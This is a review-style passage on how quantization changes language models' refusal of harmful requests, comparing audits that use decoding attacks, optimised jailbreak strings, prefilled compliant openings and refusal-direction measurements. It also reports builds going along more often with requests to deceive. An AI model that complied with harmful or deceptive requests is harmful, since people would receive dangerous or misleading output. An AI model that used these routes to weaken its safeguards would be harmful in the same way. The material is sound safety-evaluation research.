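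*Q-resafe* is also limited evidence against including harmful requests in a calibration set. Chen and colleagues trained models to comply with those requests, whereas computing an importance matrix for llama.cpp doesn't train the model to give any particular reply. The paper also didn't test harmful requests paired with refusals, which is what a careful developer would use.

AWQ is the only method in *Q-resafe* that doesn't involve fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested it under a "decoding attack", in which they changed the sampling settings to draw out harmful replies. Under that attack, Llama-2's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 29.8% at 16 bits to 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits. Comparing the 4-bit result with the original model's ASR without the attack would overstate the increase as 42 points instead of 12.6. For Gemma-7B, the ASR rose from 9.4% to 17.9% at 4 bits.

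Those losses are still substantial, and are the paper's best evidence that ordinary rounding can weaken refusal. But the 8-bit figure is hard to reconcile with other audits, which mostly find very little change at 8 bits.

Chen and colleagues conclude in *Q-resafe* that QAT preserves more safety than PTQ if the training data is harmless, but this is also uncertain. Kharinaev and colleagues found QAT worse, and the *Q-resafe* conclusion relies partly on a poor score for AWQ, which was given a harder test than the other methods. Without AWQ, LLM-QAT beats AQLM by 1.6 points at 4 bits, and QLoRA does far worse than both. These results don't transfer easily to Meta's "QLoRA" build of Llama 3.2, which went through preference training after quantization.

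### When the judge counts gibberish as compliance

Agnihotri and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 450 requests from SORRY-Bench. According to their judge, the original model fulfilled 56.7% of them and a 4-bit build fulfilled 77.6%. This difference may overstate how much refusal weakened, because many of the 4-bit build's replies were incoherent. The researchers marked a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-token sequences were repeats, which was true of 3.1% of the original's replies and 42% of the 4-bit build's. For example, when asked for the meanest possible insult, the 4-bit build kept repeating itself about "insinuating".

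The two results limit how much refusal the build can have lost. If 42% of its replies were incoherent, at most 58% can have been both coherent and compliant. At least 19.6% of all its replies must therefore have failed the repetition check and still been judged compliant. The coherent and compliant share was at least 53.6% for the original, so it rose by at most 4.4 points and may have fallen. A repetitive reply can still contain something harmful, but most of the 20.9-point rise in judged compliance probably comes from a build that had stopped working properly.

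In an extreme case reported by Al Hakim and colleagues, SmoothQuant broke Gemma-7B so badly that the build gave only invalid or irrelevant replies. Automatic classifiers still scored its attack success rate (ASR) at 100% on two sets of harmful requests. The team rightly left the build out of its later analysis, but a partly broken build is much easier to miss.

Judges that look for stock phrases make a related mistake. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a 20-token string that would make 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply with harmful requests while the original model still refused. They then added the string to 426 requests they hadn't used in the search. A phrase-matching judge classed 80.1% of the 4-bit build's replies as compliant, but SORRY-Bench's own trained judge classed 46.2% that way, hardly more than the 44.1% without the string. In a sample of 64 replies, 37 opened with "Sure", and 41 used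 the LaTeX formatting that the string seemed to request. The build therefore often agreed to help without producing anything harmful.

### Small models

The audit by Li and colleagues should be the most relevant to phones, because half of its models have fewer than 4 billion parameters. They used bitsandbytes, a common library that quantizes a model as it loads. Its 4-bit format, NF4, spaces its levels unevenly to match how weights are usually distributed. For each build, they counted a reply as a refusal if its first 64 tokens contained a word such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous".

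They report that models under 4 billion parameters suffer "substantial safety erosion". To illustrate the danger, they show a request for a phishing email that 16-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B refused and its 4-bit build fulfilled (although that model isn't one of the six in their main results). The erosion rate counts requests that the original refused and the build answered. A second rate counts every request on which the two differ. If both are shares of the same 100 prompts, as the whole-number percentages suggest, subtracting one from the other gives the number of refusals that each build gained:

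| Model | 8 bits: lost | 8 bits: gained | 4 bits: lost | 4 bits: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 8 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

At 4 bits, the six models together lost 34 refusals and gained 46. Llama-3.2-1B, which Li and colleagues cite as an example of severe degradation, refused 11 more requests after conversion than before. This increase isn't good evidence of improvement. Of the model's 21 changed answers, 16 became refusals and 5 stopped being refusals. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and this is one of twelve comparisons in the table. The detector also counts a reply as a refusal if it warns that something is "dangerous" and then explains how to do it. Still, these figures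 don't show a general loss of refusal in small models.

The results suggest that small models change more. At 4 bits, the three smallest models changed their answer on 16% of prompts on average, compared with 11% for the larger three, although Mistral-7B is an exception at 18%. Two other findings fit this pattern. Kharinaev and colleagues found that small models vary more between quantizers, and Kaya found that 4-bit builds of two 3B models shifted in opposite directions, though in different tests.

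*MOMAT* (2026) makes a stronger claim about size. After quantization, a 7B model's ASR rose by 4.4 points on AdvBench and 3.0 on a second set, while a 13B model's fell by 0.7 and 2.0. The paper suggests that a larger model has enough spare capacity to absorb the rounding. That may be right, but one pair of models is weak evidence, and both are too big for most phones. *MOMAT* also proposes a defence for quantized models, just as *Q-resafe* and Al Hakim and colleagues each propose a repair. Researchers who propose a repair have an obvious reason to choose settings in which something needs repairing, though that doesn't make their measurements wrong.

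No audit of a model released in 2026 seems to have appeared yet. SmolLM3 and Qwen3, the newest models in these results, came out in 2025.

### Korean and Arabic

Language gives the most consistent pattern in any of the audits. Al Hakim and colleagues put the harmful requests in MultiJail to each build in English, Korean and Arabic, averaging three runs. These are the shares of safe replies for each original and its 4-bit build:

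| Build | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, GPTQ | 92.9% → 93.4% | 50.9% → 43.9% | 57.1% → 55.8% |
| Gemma-7B, AWQ | 92.9% → 93.7% | 50.9% → 45.3% | 57.1% → 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 83.3% → 78.7% | 15.2% → 6.9% | 31.9% → 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 83.3% → 80.6% | 15.2% → 9.6% | 31.9% → 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 87.1% → 87.0% | 81.3% → 74.5% | 81.4% → 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 87.1% → 87.7% | 81.3% → 80.2% | 81.4% → 77.6% |

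All six builds gave fewer safe replies in Korean and Arabic, and each of these drops was larger than any drop in English. The average change was −0.9 points in English, −5.7 in Korean and −6.5 in Arabic.

The share of safe replies fell most in the GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B, by 4.6 points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic. These figures are hard to trust. The same build's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, which suggests that the conversion went badly wrong. Al Hakim and colleagues let their judge mark nonsensical or unrelated replies as invalid, so the share of safe replies can fall without any increase in harmful ones. On two English sets where they measured harmful replies directly, this build's attack success rate rose by only 0.6 and 1.3 points.

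The AWQ build of the same model is a fairer test, because it lost only 0.6 points on SafetyBench. Its rate of safe replies fell by 2.6 points in English, 5.6 in Korean and 7.2 in Arabic. The languages are in the same order as in the other build, so a broken build can't be the whole explanation.

Weak training in the other languages can't fully explain their larger losses either. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to only 15.2% of Korean requests at 16 bits, so the original model is a bigger concern for Korean speakers than its quantization. But Qwen2.5-7B was nearly as safe in Korean as in English before quantization, and its GPTQ version still lost 6.8 points in Korean and 0.1 in English. The calibration text might be responsible. Al Hakim and colleagues used the same text as the papers that introduced each quantizer, which is mainly English, so the quantizers may have treated weights that matter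 for Korean or Arabic as unimportant. They didn't try calibrating on Korean or Arabic text, which would be a fairly easy way to test this.

### Bits and quantizers

Outside *Q-resafe*, 8-bit quantization generally had little effect on refusal. Kaya found no significant shift in any 8-bit build after correcting for the number of tests. In Al Hakim and colleagues' English results, two of the three 8-bit formats changed the share of safe replies by at most 1.1 points in every model. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, compliance fell by 1.3 points for 8-bit Qwen3-4B and rose by 3.1 points for 8-bit Qwen3-1.7B.

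At 4 bits, a lot depends on how the converter chose the values. Agnihotri and colleagues made two 4-bit builds of Qwen3-4B and gave each the same 300 SORRY-Bench requests. The original fulfilled 14.7%, the AWQ build 11.0% and the other build 19.0%. In absolute terms, that is 11 requests fewer and 13 more, so either change could be chance. The rise looks more solid in their separate run with the benchmark's own judge, in which a 4-bit build fulfilled 44.1% of 426 requests and the original 35.9%. (The judge, or some other difference in set-up, more than doubled the original's score, which says a lot about comparing ASRs across papers.)

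Agnihotri and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, which measures how often a model goes along with requests to deceive. The second 4-bit build's rate rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, a much larger shift than on SORRY-Bench. They suggest this is because DeceptionBench's requests are subtler and sometimes morally grey, while SORRY-Bench's are more severe violations. If they are right, an audit that uses only blatant requests will understate how much a build has changed.

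Prasad and Pal can't separate the effect of bit width from that of the quantizer, because all their 8-bit builds used GPTQ and all their 4-bit builds used AWQ. Their reassuring 4-bit result comes only from AWQ builds, so it may not apply to 4-bit GPTQ or to the GGUF files that most people download. There is contrary evidence even for AWQ. Kaya reports that Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found changes in refusal of up to 57 points among AWQ, GPTQ and 2–3-bit GGUF builds, but none above 3 points with llama.cpp's Q4_K_M.

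Size and bit width may also interact. Park, Kim and Lee (2026), in a paper on the chat format in on-device models, wrote the beginning of a compliant reply into the model's own turn in GGUF builds and let the build continue. This tests how well a build recovers once a reply has started badly. According to Kaya, failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. An ordinary user usually can't force such a start in a phone app. Someone who controls the model file can, but could also remove the refusals outright. The result matters more as a warning about very low precision in small models, a likely choice for phones with little memory.

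### How well the original refused

Prasad and Pal conclude that 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models, since the clear loss occurred in the model with the weakest baseline. A plausible mechanism is that a small error can turn more refusals into compliance in a model that only just refuses many requests. But even if the weakest of the nine models were no more vulnerable than the others, it would have a one-in-nine chance of showing the largest loss.

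Other results partly support the idea. On the English HEx-PHI requests, Al Hakim and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B had the highest original ASR, at 12.7%, and that ASR rose the most in its two 4-bit builds, by 2.3 and 1.3 points. On Do-Not-Answer, another English set, ASR rose the most in Gemma-7B's builds, by 2.9 and 2.6 points, although Llama-3.1-8B had started with a higher ASR. The idea also doesn't explain why several builds in these audits became stricter, since a model with many borderline answers should change a lot of them in both directions.

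How one measures the original model's strength also matters. On a plain AdvBench test, Llama-2-7B looks far stronger than Gemma-7B, with an ASR of 0.3% against 9.2%. Under Chen and colleagues' decoding attack, Llama-2's ASR is 29.8% and Gemma's is 9.4%, and 4-bit AWQ weakens Llama-2 more. A developer who relied on the plain test alone would have thought Llama-2 safe to quantize.

### Sampling temperature

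That reversal comes from *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often. Many chat apps use a temperature well above 0, while many audits use 0 because it makes results repeatable. For Llama-2, the attack on its sampling settings raised the ASR by 29.5 points before any quantization, more than twice the increase that AWQ then added.

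Prasad and Pal tested six temperatures from 0 to 1.0 and also found that sampling was a larger risk than quantization. In vulnerable models, up to 53.0% of refusal decisions flipped at temperature 1.0, even when the average ASR hardly changed. Quantization and temperature didn't systematically compound each other. Prasad and Pal's index of the combined effect, which is positive when the two together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045.

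*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found similar flips without comparing precisions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at 1.0. Yet across the four models in that study, compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, perhaps because the replies had become less coherent. If a developer samples one reply from the original model and one from a 4-bit build, and only one of them refuses, quantization may not be the cause, since the original might also have answered differently on a second try.

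## Is the change due to quantization, or would any error of that size cause it?

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits is one of many ways to change them by the same amount. If refusal is simply fragile, most changes of that size would weaken it, and a build's shift would reflect the model more than the quantizer. If the pattern of the rounding error matters, two builds of one model could shift in opposite directions, which might explain why the audits disagree. In November 2026, Kaya tested these explanations by giving models artificial errors of the same size as the real one. In the two small models with a clear shift, artificial errors also changed compliance, by up to about seven points, but in either direction, so the shift depended on the particular error and not just its size.

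### Kaya's two settings

Kaya converted Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with mlx-lm, mainly in its default 4-bit format, and gave each quantized build and its original the same prompts. The first setting used 562 plainly harmful requests. For each request, Kaya gave both models the same first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let them continue, because any weakening of refusal should be easiest to see there. Those tokens came from a copy of the same model with its refusal direction removed.

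In the second setting, which is closer to ordinary misuse, the model wrote the opening words of its own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public set.

Kaya used a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, to judge whether each reply did what the request asked, and also labelled 800 replies from the first setting by hand without seeing which build had produced them. Kaya pre-registered the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

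### Shift and churn

Quantizing to 8 bits barely changes a model, so an 8-bit build shows how often labels change without any important change to the model. Kaya's 8-bit builds predicted reference text about as well as their originals. Yet when Kaya supplied the opening, only 8% of 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies matched the original's token for token, compared with 35% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B. A tiny error can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the reply.

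Many of these changes were harmless rewordings, but the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. No rate moved significantly, because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, give a formula for benchmark scores that separates the number of changes from their direction. Applied to compliance, it becomes:

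shift = churn × (2f − 1)

Here f is the share of changed prompts on which the build complies and the original doesn't. If f is one half, the shift is zero however high the churn. These are Kaya's results with the opening supplied (some of the counts follow from the published rates by arithmetic):

| Build | Only the build complied | Only the original complied | Churn | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
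| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit | 29 | 25 | 9.6% | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 25 | 32 | 10.1% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8-bit | 5 | 12 | 3.0% | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | 68 | 33 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 52 | 52 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | 18 | 27 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

The 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B have almost the same churn, but only Qwen2.5-3B has a shift. The significance test uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. If quantization had no net effect, these changes should split about evenly between the two directions, and a split of 68 to 33 would be very unlikely.

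Larger studies of other behaviours show the same cancellation. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared 50 quantized models with their originals. Up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Responses the original model was very uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than those it was confident about. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested a 27B model that chooses among fixed options. Its Q4_K_M build changed 1,000 of 31,275 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another, so the score fell by six questions.

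High churn still matters to the person who gets a harmful answer that the original model would have refused to give. But it can't show that a build is less safe overall, because other people will be refused answers that the original would have given.

### How often labels change without quantization

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four 16-bit models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs, depending on the model.

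Even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label. Part of the cause is floating-point arithmetic. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a busy graphics card doesn't always use the same order. Qwen2.5-7B produced identical text under all five seeds for only 17.6% of prompts, compared with 73.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

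The judge also added noise. Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but for 9 of those prompts the judge gave the replies different labels. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 label changes at temperature 0.

The type of request also affects stability. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's 20 replies to it had the same label. This was true of 89% of copyright requests, 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. An audit with many copyright prompts will therefore show high churn whatever it compares.

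A model's answers can also change depending on which other requests the server is processing. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran three small models at temperature 0 and varied how requests were batched. Automatic scoring found label changes on 0.51% of safety prompts. Kadadekar reviewed 63 of the changed cases by hand and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which suggests a true rate of about 0.16%. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect prompts, 22 changed label under the standard software, but none did under routines that keep the order of arithmetic fixed.

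In *Exact on Paper* (2026), those routines eliminated the noise from reordering requests, but storing the weights in an 8-bit floating-point format still changed 3.4% of graded answers. Rounding evidently changes some answers by itself.

Blagojevich and Sunderland compared the effects of quantization with noise from the computing setup on the same 2,400 decisions. Restarting the server or changing the software, batch size or arithmetic routine changed between 0% and 0.92% of answers. Quantizing to 8 bits changed 0.88% to 2.12%, and quantizing to 4 bits changed 3.50% to 5.79%. The 4-bit effects are clearly larger than the noise, while the smallest 8-bit effects are hard to tell apart from it. These figures come from two related models that choose among options, so they can't be applied directly to refusal, which involves a long written reply.

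The output of on-device software can vary less from run to run than a server's because the software often handles one request at a time. Restarting llama.cpp changed none of Blagojevich and Sunderland's 2,400 answers. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two 16-bit models on a laptop and got identical text every time. Random arithmetic noise therefore can't explain Kaya's results.

Random sampling adds much more variation. When Kaya sampled at temperature 0.7, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit build on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%. Most of this disagreement would have occurred without quantization. Kaya measured the shifts themselves at temperature 0, so their size in an ordinary app is less certain.

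### Two shifts in opposite directions

With the opening supplied, the original Qwen2.5-3B gave a harmful continuation for 18.0% of requests and the 4-bit build did so for 24.2%, according to Kaya's main judge. This is a shift of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.8). The shift was 11.0 points when measured with a second judge, Llama Guard 3. Neither of the other two models had a significant shift in this setting.

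Qwen2.5-3B's shift was much larger under the human labels, at 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Replies were capped at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached that limit. Many opened with something like a refusal, then began to comply and were cut off. Kaya tended to count those as harmful, while the judge usually counted a reply as harmful only if it included the harmful content itself.

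The direction of the result from human labels is more reliable than its size. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge's labels differed, and found that only the 4-bit model's reply was harmful in 34 and only the original model's reply was harmful in 9. Those pairs contribute about 4.4 points to the estimate. The remaining 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs on which the judge's labels matched. Half of that sample represents 393 prompts, so relabelling a single reply in that half could change the estimate by nearly three points.

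Kaya was also the only annotator, and agreed with the judge on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was moderate, at between 0.50 and 0.60. For two of the three models, it was below the 0.60 minimum that Kaya had set in advance. Kaya had planned to label another 100 pairs with matching labels if this happened. That would have narrowed the interval, but Kaya didn't do it.

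Qwen2.5-3B's shift doesn't depend entirely on a long supplied opening. The shift was 6.8 points with two tokens supplied. With none, the build complied with 4.3% of the plain harmful requests, up from 1.6%. This small absolute increase is probably the most relevant change for an ordinary user, and it remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Llama-3.2-3B shifted the other way when it wrote the opening of its replies itself. The original fulfilled 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit build 34.8%, a fall of 10.3 points (interval 6.2 to 14.0). Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit build complied on 13. The 8-bit build showed no significant shift. When Kaya began the replies to the same prompts with a generic compliant opening, the 4-bit shift shrank to −1.3 points, which was not significant.

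Kaya chose this test after seeing a fall of 14.5 points on 200 other prompts. Qwen3-4B became 10.0 points more compliant on that first set, but its shift on the new prompts was only 3.8 points and wasn't statistically significant after correction. Effects often shrink when researchers select the largest early results for retesting, so a small audit can easily produce exaggerated estimates if it doesn't include fresh prompts.

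4-bit Llama-3.2-3B also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5% for the original), while its refusal of ordinary safe requests hardly changed. It seems to have become more likely to refuse requests in that style rather than better at recognising harm, so its extra refusals don't show that it is safer. However, the comparison on harmless requests was exploratory, and Kaya didn't correct it for multiple tests.

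### Building errors of the same size

To find out what caused the shifts, Kaya worked from the rounding error itself. For each matrix of weights W that the quantizer rounds to Ŵ, the error is

E = Ŵ − W

Take the four weights from the earlier example, 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04. Each altered model adds a different error to the same 16-bit weights (the shuffled and Gaussian rows are made-up examples):

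| Version | Error added | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, W + E | −0.02, 0, −0.03, −0.04 | 0.10, −0.70, 0.30, 0 |
| Mirror image, W − E | 0.02, 0, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.14, −0.70, 0.36, 0.08 |
| Shuffled | −0.04, −0.03, 0, −0.02 | 0.08, −0.73, 0.33, 0.02 |
| Gaussian (random noise) | −0.045, 0.020, 0.020, −0.009 | 0.075, −0.680, 0.350, 0.031 |
| Half-size, W + ½E | −0.01, 0, −0.015, −0.02 | 0.11, −0.70, 0.315, 0.02 |

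The first four errors have the same overall size, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. Each of them tests a different explanation:

- **The real error in a 16-bit model** checks whether the changed weights are enough to produce the shift. If it disappeared here, the cause might be the software that runs 4-bit files.
- **The mirror image** changes every weight by the same amount in the opposite direction. If only the size of each change mattered, it would shift the model the same way as the real error.
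- **Shuffling** keeps the same set of errors within each group of 64 weights but assigns them to different weights. This tests whether it matters which weight gets which error.
- **Gaussian noise** keeps only the total size of the error in each row of the matrix, and so tests whether size alone is enough.

Kaya also scaled the real error by a factor a, giving W + aE, to see whether a larger dose produces a larger shift. These are the shifts in percentage points:

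| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error in a 16-bit model | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

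The real error reproduced both shifts at 16 bits, so the weights were responsible. The six random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, both close to zero. The mirror image shifted each model in the opposite direction. Neither of these opposite shifts was significant by itself, but each mirror image differed clearly from the real build.

Scaling the error changed compliance almost in proportion, as one would expect if small changes to the weights have roughly additive effects on compliance. If an error then changes compliance by k, its mirror image changes it by −k and half the error changes it by k/2, while random errors are about as likely to raise compliance as to lower it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the half-size error cut compliance by 5.8 points even though it barely changed how well the model predicted text.

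The fit is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B. Its mirror image raised compliance by only 3.7 points, not the roughly 10 expected from a purely proportional effect. The real and mirror results average to a fall of 3.3 points, which doesn't depend on the sign of the error. The three shuffled versions also lowered compliance, by an average of 4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. Up to about a third of the real fall may therefore be this model's general response to being disturbed.

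Kaya concludes that both shifts are specific to the rounding error. A different error of the same size does usually give a different result, but that doesn't show that rounding is a special kind of damage. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of random errors. Llama-3.2-3B's six random results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build's result is less than two standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap is nearly three standard deviations. Rounding's effect could still be typical of a wide range that errors of this size produce, and six random errors are too few to rule that out.

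Other studies have used similar controls on different behaviours. *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared quantization with artificial noise of equal size on a word-prediction test. The two did similar damage in BLOOM models but not in LLaMA models. Errors that grew with the size of the weight or activation did the least harm, so where the errors fell mattered on this test too.

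Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found that where the error falls has a much larger effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a copy that had been told to love pandas, and the trained model named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time. One 4-bit quantizer, HQQ, raised this to 61–67% and another, NF4, lowered it to 28–30%, although their errors differed in size by only about 4%. Control models stayed near 17%. Shuffling HQQ's error left the preference anywhere from 0.22 to 1.58 times as strong as before, measured against the controls.

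When Masud and Shefa trained the preference with text that openly mentioned pandas, the choice of quantizer made about a fifth as much difference. Developers also train refusal openly, with examples of refusals, so refusal may be closer to this case. But the openly trained models had gone through far fewer training steps, which could instead explain why the quantizer mattered less.

However, some evidence suggests that refusal is fragile to errors in general. In *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), quantization, weight noise and activation noise all raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate. But the noise didn't match the quantizer's error in size, so the experiment can't show whether quantization weakens refusal more than any other error of that size would. For other abilities, the size of the error can account for most of the damage. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They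 Remove* (2026) reports that, after a step that spreads out the outliers in 4-bit activations, noise of the same size as the quantization error reproduced 81% to 121% of the damage to a model's ability to continue a repeated pattern.

### Other quantizers at similar bit widths

If the particular error matters, changing the quantizer should change the result even when the file size stays the same. Kaya tested this in the two settings that had shown a shift:

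| 4-bit build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlx-lm default | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| llama.cpp's Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama-3.2-3B's, although its files use the same number of bits as the default. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly. Its larger size doesn't explain this, because an mlx-lm build of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5.00 bits per weight still shifted by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M did, however, change the label on 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's prompts and 11.5% of Llama-3.2-3B's.

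These results make Q4_K_M look like a fairly good choice, and Kadadekar's separate audit of quantized models also found that it changed refusal only slightly. But Kaya tested it on only two models, and without the importance matrix that many downloadable files use. Kaya also didn't test bitsandbytes, quantization-aware training or chip makers' own pipelines. Because the results depend so much on the exact error, there is little reason to assume that an untested build will behave like a tested one.

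### What happens along the refusal direction

The errors might change compliance by moving the model's activations along its refusal direction. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that a single direction still controls refusal after compression, so the mechanism appears to survive. Kaya measured how far each build's activations pointed along the original model's refusal direction just before the build began its response. A lower value should mean less refusal.

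The first measurements were consistent with this. With the opening supplied, the value fell by 0.80 in 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B and rose by 0.13 in its mirror image. Halving the error reduced the drop to 0.36, and doubling it increased the drop to 2.16. In 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, which refused more jailbreak prompts, the value rose by 0.13, and it fell by the same amount in the mirror image.

But the value poorly predicted which builds would change their behaviour. One Gaussian version of Qwen2.5-3B lowered it by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, and neither became significantly more compliant. On jailbreak prompts, the default 4-bit build lowered it by 1.42, but compliance didn't change significantly. In Llama-3.2-3B, doubling the error produced the largest fall in compliance but moved the value towards less refusal.

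Across all the builds in each setting, a lower value was only loosely associated with more compliance. The rank correlation was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B, which was not significant, and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B, which was barely significant. Kaya measured only one direction, and other directions or later stages of the reply may matter as much. For now, a developer can't use this measurement in place of reading the replies.

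## What happens when activations or the attention cache are quantized too?

Kaya's builds, like most of those in the audits, rounded only the weights. A build can also round its activations and its KV cache, and the evidence on how that affects refusal looks contradictory. In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rounded only the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to 8 bits, and the model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.19% to 41.92%. When other researchers rounded the same model's cache to 8 bits, it lost one refusal out of 484. Much of the gap may be due to how many numbers share a scaling factor.

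### Sharing a scale

A layer's activations form a table with a row for each token and a column for each channel. The very large values tend to sit in the same few columns whatever the token. A quantizer can give the whole table one scale (per-tensor), each row its own (per-token) or each column its own (per-channel). Take two made-up tokens with three channels, of which the third is an outlier, and round them to 4 bits with the symmetric formula:

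| Scale | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.40, −0.35, 14 | 0.70, 0.20, 4.2 |
| Per-tensor | 0, 0, 14 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Per-token | 0, 0, 14 | 0.60, 0, 4.2 |
| Per-channel | 0.40, −0.35, 14 | 0.70, 0.20, 4 |

Using a separate scale for each token keeps the 14 in token 1 from distorting the values in token 2, but an outlier can still distort the small values in its own token. SmoothQuant reduces this problem by shrinking the outlier channels before rounding.

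Per-channel scales work best here, but they don't suit integer arithmetic. For token t, a layer adds up products over the channels c. If the scale depends only on the token, it comes out of the sum:

Σ x w ≈ s_t × s_w × Σ x_int w_int

If the scale depends on the channel, it has to stay inside:

Σ x w ≈ s_w × Σ s_c x_int w_int

The chip would then have to multiply every product by its own scale, which throws away the advantage of using integers.

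The converter also has to decide when to set the scale. A *static* scale is computed from calibration text and then stays fixed. If the largest value in that text is 6, a value of 14 in a real conversation is clipped to 6. If the text instead contains an outlier of 60, ordinary activations that reach 6 use only a tenth of the available levels. A *dynamic* scale is computed from the values that occur while the model runs, which avoids both problems but takes time. Al Hakim and colleagues found dynamic methods more stable than static ones, although the methods they compared also differed in other ways.

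According to *EdgeFlow* and *Quant.npu*, phone NPUs are mostly limited to one static scale per tensor. Phone CPUs can use dynamic scales, and Meta's model card for Llama 3.2 specifies one per token.

Extra bits can make up for a coarse scale. Qualcomm's GENIE runtime uses a very coarse scale, but its 16-bit activations have 65,535 steps, compared with 255 for 8-bit integers. A channel that spans 1% of the tensor's range gets about 655 steps at 16 bits and only two or three at 8 bits.

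### Rounding only the activations

To isolate the effect of activations, Zhang and colleagues kept every weight at 16 bits. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and judged the replies with a HarmBench classifier, which they had fine-tuned further on 120 hand-labelled examples. The original model fulfilled one request. The table gives the results for SmoothQuant and for OmniQuant, a related method that tunes its settings on calibration data:

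| Activations | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Rise in perplexity | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 8.05 | – | 0.19% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 9.56 | 19% | 41.92% |
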